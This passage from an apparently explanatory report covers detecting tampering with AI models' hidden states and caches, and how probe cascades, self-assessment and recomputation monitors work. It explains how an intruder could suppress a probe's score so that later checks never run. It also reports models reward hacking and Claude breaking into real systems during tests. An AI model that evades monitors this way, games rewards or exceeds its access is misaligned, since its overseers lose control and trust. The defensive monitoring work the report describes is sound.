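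Both cascades rely on probes with known weaknesses. The window-average probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another AI model had disguised as stories. Flash missed 14% and 21% of these attacks, respectively. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Cunningham and colleagues truncated conversations to 20,000 tokens when they compared probe designs, so their comparison doesn't show how Anthropic's probe would handle inputs near a million tokens.

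### Monitors for misbehaving models and accounts

OpenAI uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour by its own models. According to *Rogue AI Agents*, an essay on monitoring, these classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.

Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining models' internals, has built probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of runs, across three open models and three tests of agents. The researchers computed a direction as the difference between average hidden states on simple made-up coding examples. To check what it represented, they searched internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One described manufacturers who design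 computers to be fast only during speed tests.

Goodfire states that its probes catch cases that a language model reading the written reasoning misses, but these are the vendor's own results. A behaviour that occurs in at least half of all runs is also much easier to monitor than tampering, which might affect one request in ten thousand.

Anthropic added another kind of monitor in June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a short instruction that the system appends after each of Claude's replies. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of those most in need of review. These figures don't account for harm that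 the stronger classifier missed.

Self-assessment needs little compute because the conversation is already in the KV cache. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the extra compute below 2%. According to the report, Anthropic doesn't use the assessments to block requests immediately because, in tests, blocking lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers learned from each refusal what to change. Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team. One such review found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse.

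### What these monitors would miss

None of these monitors has tampering as its target:

| Monitor | Built to catch | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Hidden states at all layers, then text |
| Gemini probes | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Hidden states at one layer, then text |
| OpenAI's first layer | Misaligned behaviour by its models | Hidden states |
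| Goodfire's probes | Reward hacking | Hidden states |
| Self-assessment | Misuse of Claude | Claude's own report |

The published tests, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Kramár and colleagues, used attacks made through prompts. Neither paper describes a test in which someone changed the model's vectors directly. Anthropic writes that an attacker can trick Claude's output but that "it's much harder to manipulate its internal representations". That claim applies to attackers who craft inputs, not to an intruder who can write to the server's memory.

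If an intruder steered a purchasing department's model towards Halden, a probe for weapons or cyberattacks would have nothing to detect. If the intruder suppressed refusal of a harmful request, a content probe might still flag it, since models can represent harmfulness separately from refusal. But someone who can edit hidden states and knows the probe's direction could also lower its score.

In a cascade that starts with a probe, pushing the probe's score down would also disable the later stages, because the text classifier never examines an exchange that the probe doesn't escalate. Even if the exchange gets that far, a low probe score can outweigh the text classifier's score when the two are combined. Suppose the threshold is zero, the text classifier gives a clearly harmful exchange a score of 4, and tampering has lowered the probe's score to −6. The final score is 0.55 × (−6) + 0.45 ×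 4 = −1.5, so the system lets the answer through.

Two small changes would help. An operator could record cases where the probe and the text classifier strongly disagree, since this may be a sign of tampering. The operator could also send a random 1% of all exchanges to the text classifier, whatever the probe's score. In a system that already escalates 5.5% of exchanges, this would add less than a fifth to the classifier's workload. If an intruder altered 300 exchanges, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The classifier would still have to recognise the answer as harmful, so neither change would expose a biased comparison of bids.

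Claude assesses its own answer with the same weights and cache that produced it, so an altered cache could distort both the answer and the assessment. A separate text classifier is more independent because it has its own weights and computes its own vectors.

### From thousands of alarms to a few

An operator who wants to catch tampering would need a detector built for it, and because attacks are rare, most of its alarms could be false. In the earlier example using MechAudit's rates, a million requests containing 100 attacks would produce 81 true alarms and about 7,000 false ones, so only about 1.1% of the alarms would be real.

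A second stage must therefore dismiss nearly all of the false alarms without dismissing the real ones. Suppose it recognises 90% of the attacks it receives, which leaves 73 of the original 100. Its own false-positive rate then determines whether people can handle the remaining alarms:

| Second stage's false-positive rate | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 9% |
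| 1% | 70 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 91% |

The second stage has to clear 99% of the harmless requests it receives if about half of the final alarms are to be real. These requests are also harder to classify than average, because the first stage has already misclassified them. If unusual formatting sets off both stages, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary traffic could have a much higher rate on these requests. Developers should test the second stage on requests that the first has flagged.

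Anthropic's cascade suggests that this level is achievable for misuse detection. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges was flagged.

At larger scales, even the second stage has to be automatic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9%. A person spending one minute on each would need about 153,000 hours, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

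Recomputation is a promising second stage for detecting tampering because it relies on different evidence. Recomputing all traffic would take far too much compute, but 7,081 alarms are only 0.7% of a million requests. A mismatch beyond normal rounding suggests that the vectors were altered. A match means the text itself probably caused the alarm, because it either contains a jailbreak or is harmless but unusual. Most of the attacks in MechAudit's tests came through text, so recomputation would not confirm them, and a text classifier should examine the alarms that match.

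Grouping alarms can also separate real attacks from false alarms that occur by chance. A customer who sends 50 harmless requests has about a 0.5% chance of setting off three or more false alarms at a rate of 0.70% each, if the alarms are independent. An attacker who sends 50 attacks would almost certainly set off more than three. In practice, false alarms cluster, since a customer with an odd document format may set off the detector every day. Anthropic groups alarms by organisation because it is looking for abusive customers. An operator looking for tampering should also group them by server, cache block, adapter and model version, because the customer whose request raises the alarm may be the victim.

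### Where to put the monitor

A probe usually gets hidden states from the program that runs the model. Someone who controls that program can give the probe clean hidden states while the model continues with altered ones, so the probe works correctly but doesn't detect the manipulation. Moving the probe to another machine doesn't solve this if the compromised server still supplies the hidden states.

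| Position | Who could still defeat it |
|---|---|
| Inside the serving program | Anyone who can change that program, including a supplier whose code runs in it |
| On another machine, with vectors copied from the server | Anyone who controls the copying |
| On another machine, recomputing vectors from recorded text | Anyone who can alter the record or the trusted copy |
| On another machine, checking the answer the customer received | Anyone content with an answer that is wrong but looks harmless |

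A sensible arrangement would combine the first position, which takes little enough compute to run on all traffic, with occasional recomputation on a machine that has separate administrators and passwords. That machine should get the text from the gateway that customers connect to, because a compromised server could also falsify its own logs.

Operators can test the monitoring setup with planted attacks. Every few hours, the operator adds a known steering vector to a test request and checks that an alarm follows. If none does, either the monitor has failed or something is replacing the activation vectors before they reach it. The test requests should resemble ordinary traffic, because an intruder who recognised them could let only their alarms through.

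A monitor also has to cover every route to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Test systems, internal tools and contractors' accounts often share servers or model files with the public service, so an intruder could begin an attack there. A simple safeguard is to compare the number of requests that reach the model with the number of scores the monitor records, and investigate any difference.

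### What to record

Keeping every hidden state is impractical. In Llama-3.1-8B, one hidden state takes 8,192 bytes, so 32 layers take about 0.26 MB per token. A conversation of 2,000 tokens would need about 524 MB, and a million such conversations would need 524 TB. Storing vectors only for the 7,081 flagged requests would take about 3.7 TB, which an operator could keep for a few weeks. For the rest, a small record is enough to support most investigations:

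| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact tokens, images and supplied embeddings | Run the request again |
| Hashes of the weights, adapters, templates and code | Find out whether the model had changed |
| Identity of each reused cache block | Find every request that used an altered block |
| Random seed and sampling settings | Compare the answer with a clean model's |
| Short fingerprints of hidden states | Check the vectors without storing them in full |
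| Scores from each monitor, with its version and threshold | Find gradual changes and disagreements |
| Authorised steering vectors | Separate permitted changes from attacks |
| Server and time | Find out whether alarms come from one machine |

The server should send these records to storage it can't edit later. A compromised server could still send false fingerprints, so the records don't prove what it computed.

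Stored hidden states need the same protection as the conversations themselves, because researchers have recovered prompts from them. Storing them is therefore a problem for customers who don't allow the provider to keep their data. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one compromise, a service that entered public testing in November. The service helps these customers find misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in their own cloud. A provider could store records for tampering investigations the same way.

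An operator also needs to know where all the records are. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Its staff found these tests in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. One contained the fourth incident, in which the model had broken into a system in January.

### When to recompute, block, quarantine or roll back

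Recomputation makes sense after an alarm, on a random sample of traffic, and before a server reuses a cache entry that affects many customers. Operators should also recompute a larger sample after any event that gives someone a chance to interfere, such as a software update, a new adapter or a suspected break-in.

The response should depend on how much the evidence proves and how much harm a delay could do:

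| Finding | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| One alarm on an ordinary question | Save the evidence and run the second stage |
| One alarm before a payment, deletion or other irreversible action | Hold the action until the second stage finishes |
| Text classifier confirms a harmful answer | Block the answer |
| A cached block doesn't match its text | Quarantine the block, recompute it, and trace the requests that used it |
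| Mismatches on one server only | Remove the server from service and preserve its memory |
| Mismatches on every server with the same model version | Roll back to the last version that passed its checks |
| Alarms everywhere, but the vectors match | Check for a change in traffic before changing the model |

Blocking tells attackers what to avoid, as Anthropic's tests of self-assessment showed. An operator who finds an altered cache block could instead replace it quietly and keep monitoring whoever altered it. That would be irresponsible if the next altered answer might cause the system to send money or delete files.

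Operators should quarantine a block before deleting it, because an investigator may need to compare it with other altered blocks or extract the direction of the attack. Once the operator has that direction, they can use a probe for it to search stored vectors for earlier cases.

Rolling back a model is more disruptive and can fail in two ways. If the servers keep their caches, the restored model may reuse keys and values that the tampered version computed, so the operator has to clear every affected entry. The detectors also need thresholds for the restored version, because hidden states differ between versions. Storing each version's thresholds and clean reference measurements with its model file would avoid having to collect them again in an emergency.

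A rollback helps only if the tampering is in the files. An intruder with access to the server can also alter the restored model, so the operator has to close that access first. If the tampering predates every saved version, as with a backdoor from the original supplier, a rollback won't remove it.

### What customers of a closed model cannot check

A company that uses a closed model through an API receives text and perhaps some token probabilities. It can't hash the weights, measure hidden states, examine the cache or find out which adapter was active. It can't recompute anything either, because it has no trusted copy of the model. Even Token-DiFR, which works from logs, requires a trusted copy and the random seed.

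Customers also can't tell whether a provider's monitors are running. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers lasted about eleven months, and the public learned of it from the company's own risk report, published in August 2026. A customer could ask a provider which traffic its monitors cover, whether anyone has tested them against altered vectors, how long it keeps the evidence and whether it would notify affected customers.

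Customers can still test the model's behaviour. The purchasing department could submit each pair of bids twice, with the suppliers' names exchanged. If the model recommends Halden both times, it is responding to the name and not the bid. This test would reveal a bias, but not whether it came from an intruder's steering vector or from training. It would also miss an attack that affects only certain conversations. For an expensive contract, the department could get a second recommendation from an unrelated model, because an attack on one model's vectors rarely works on another's.
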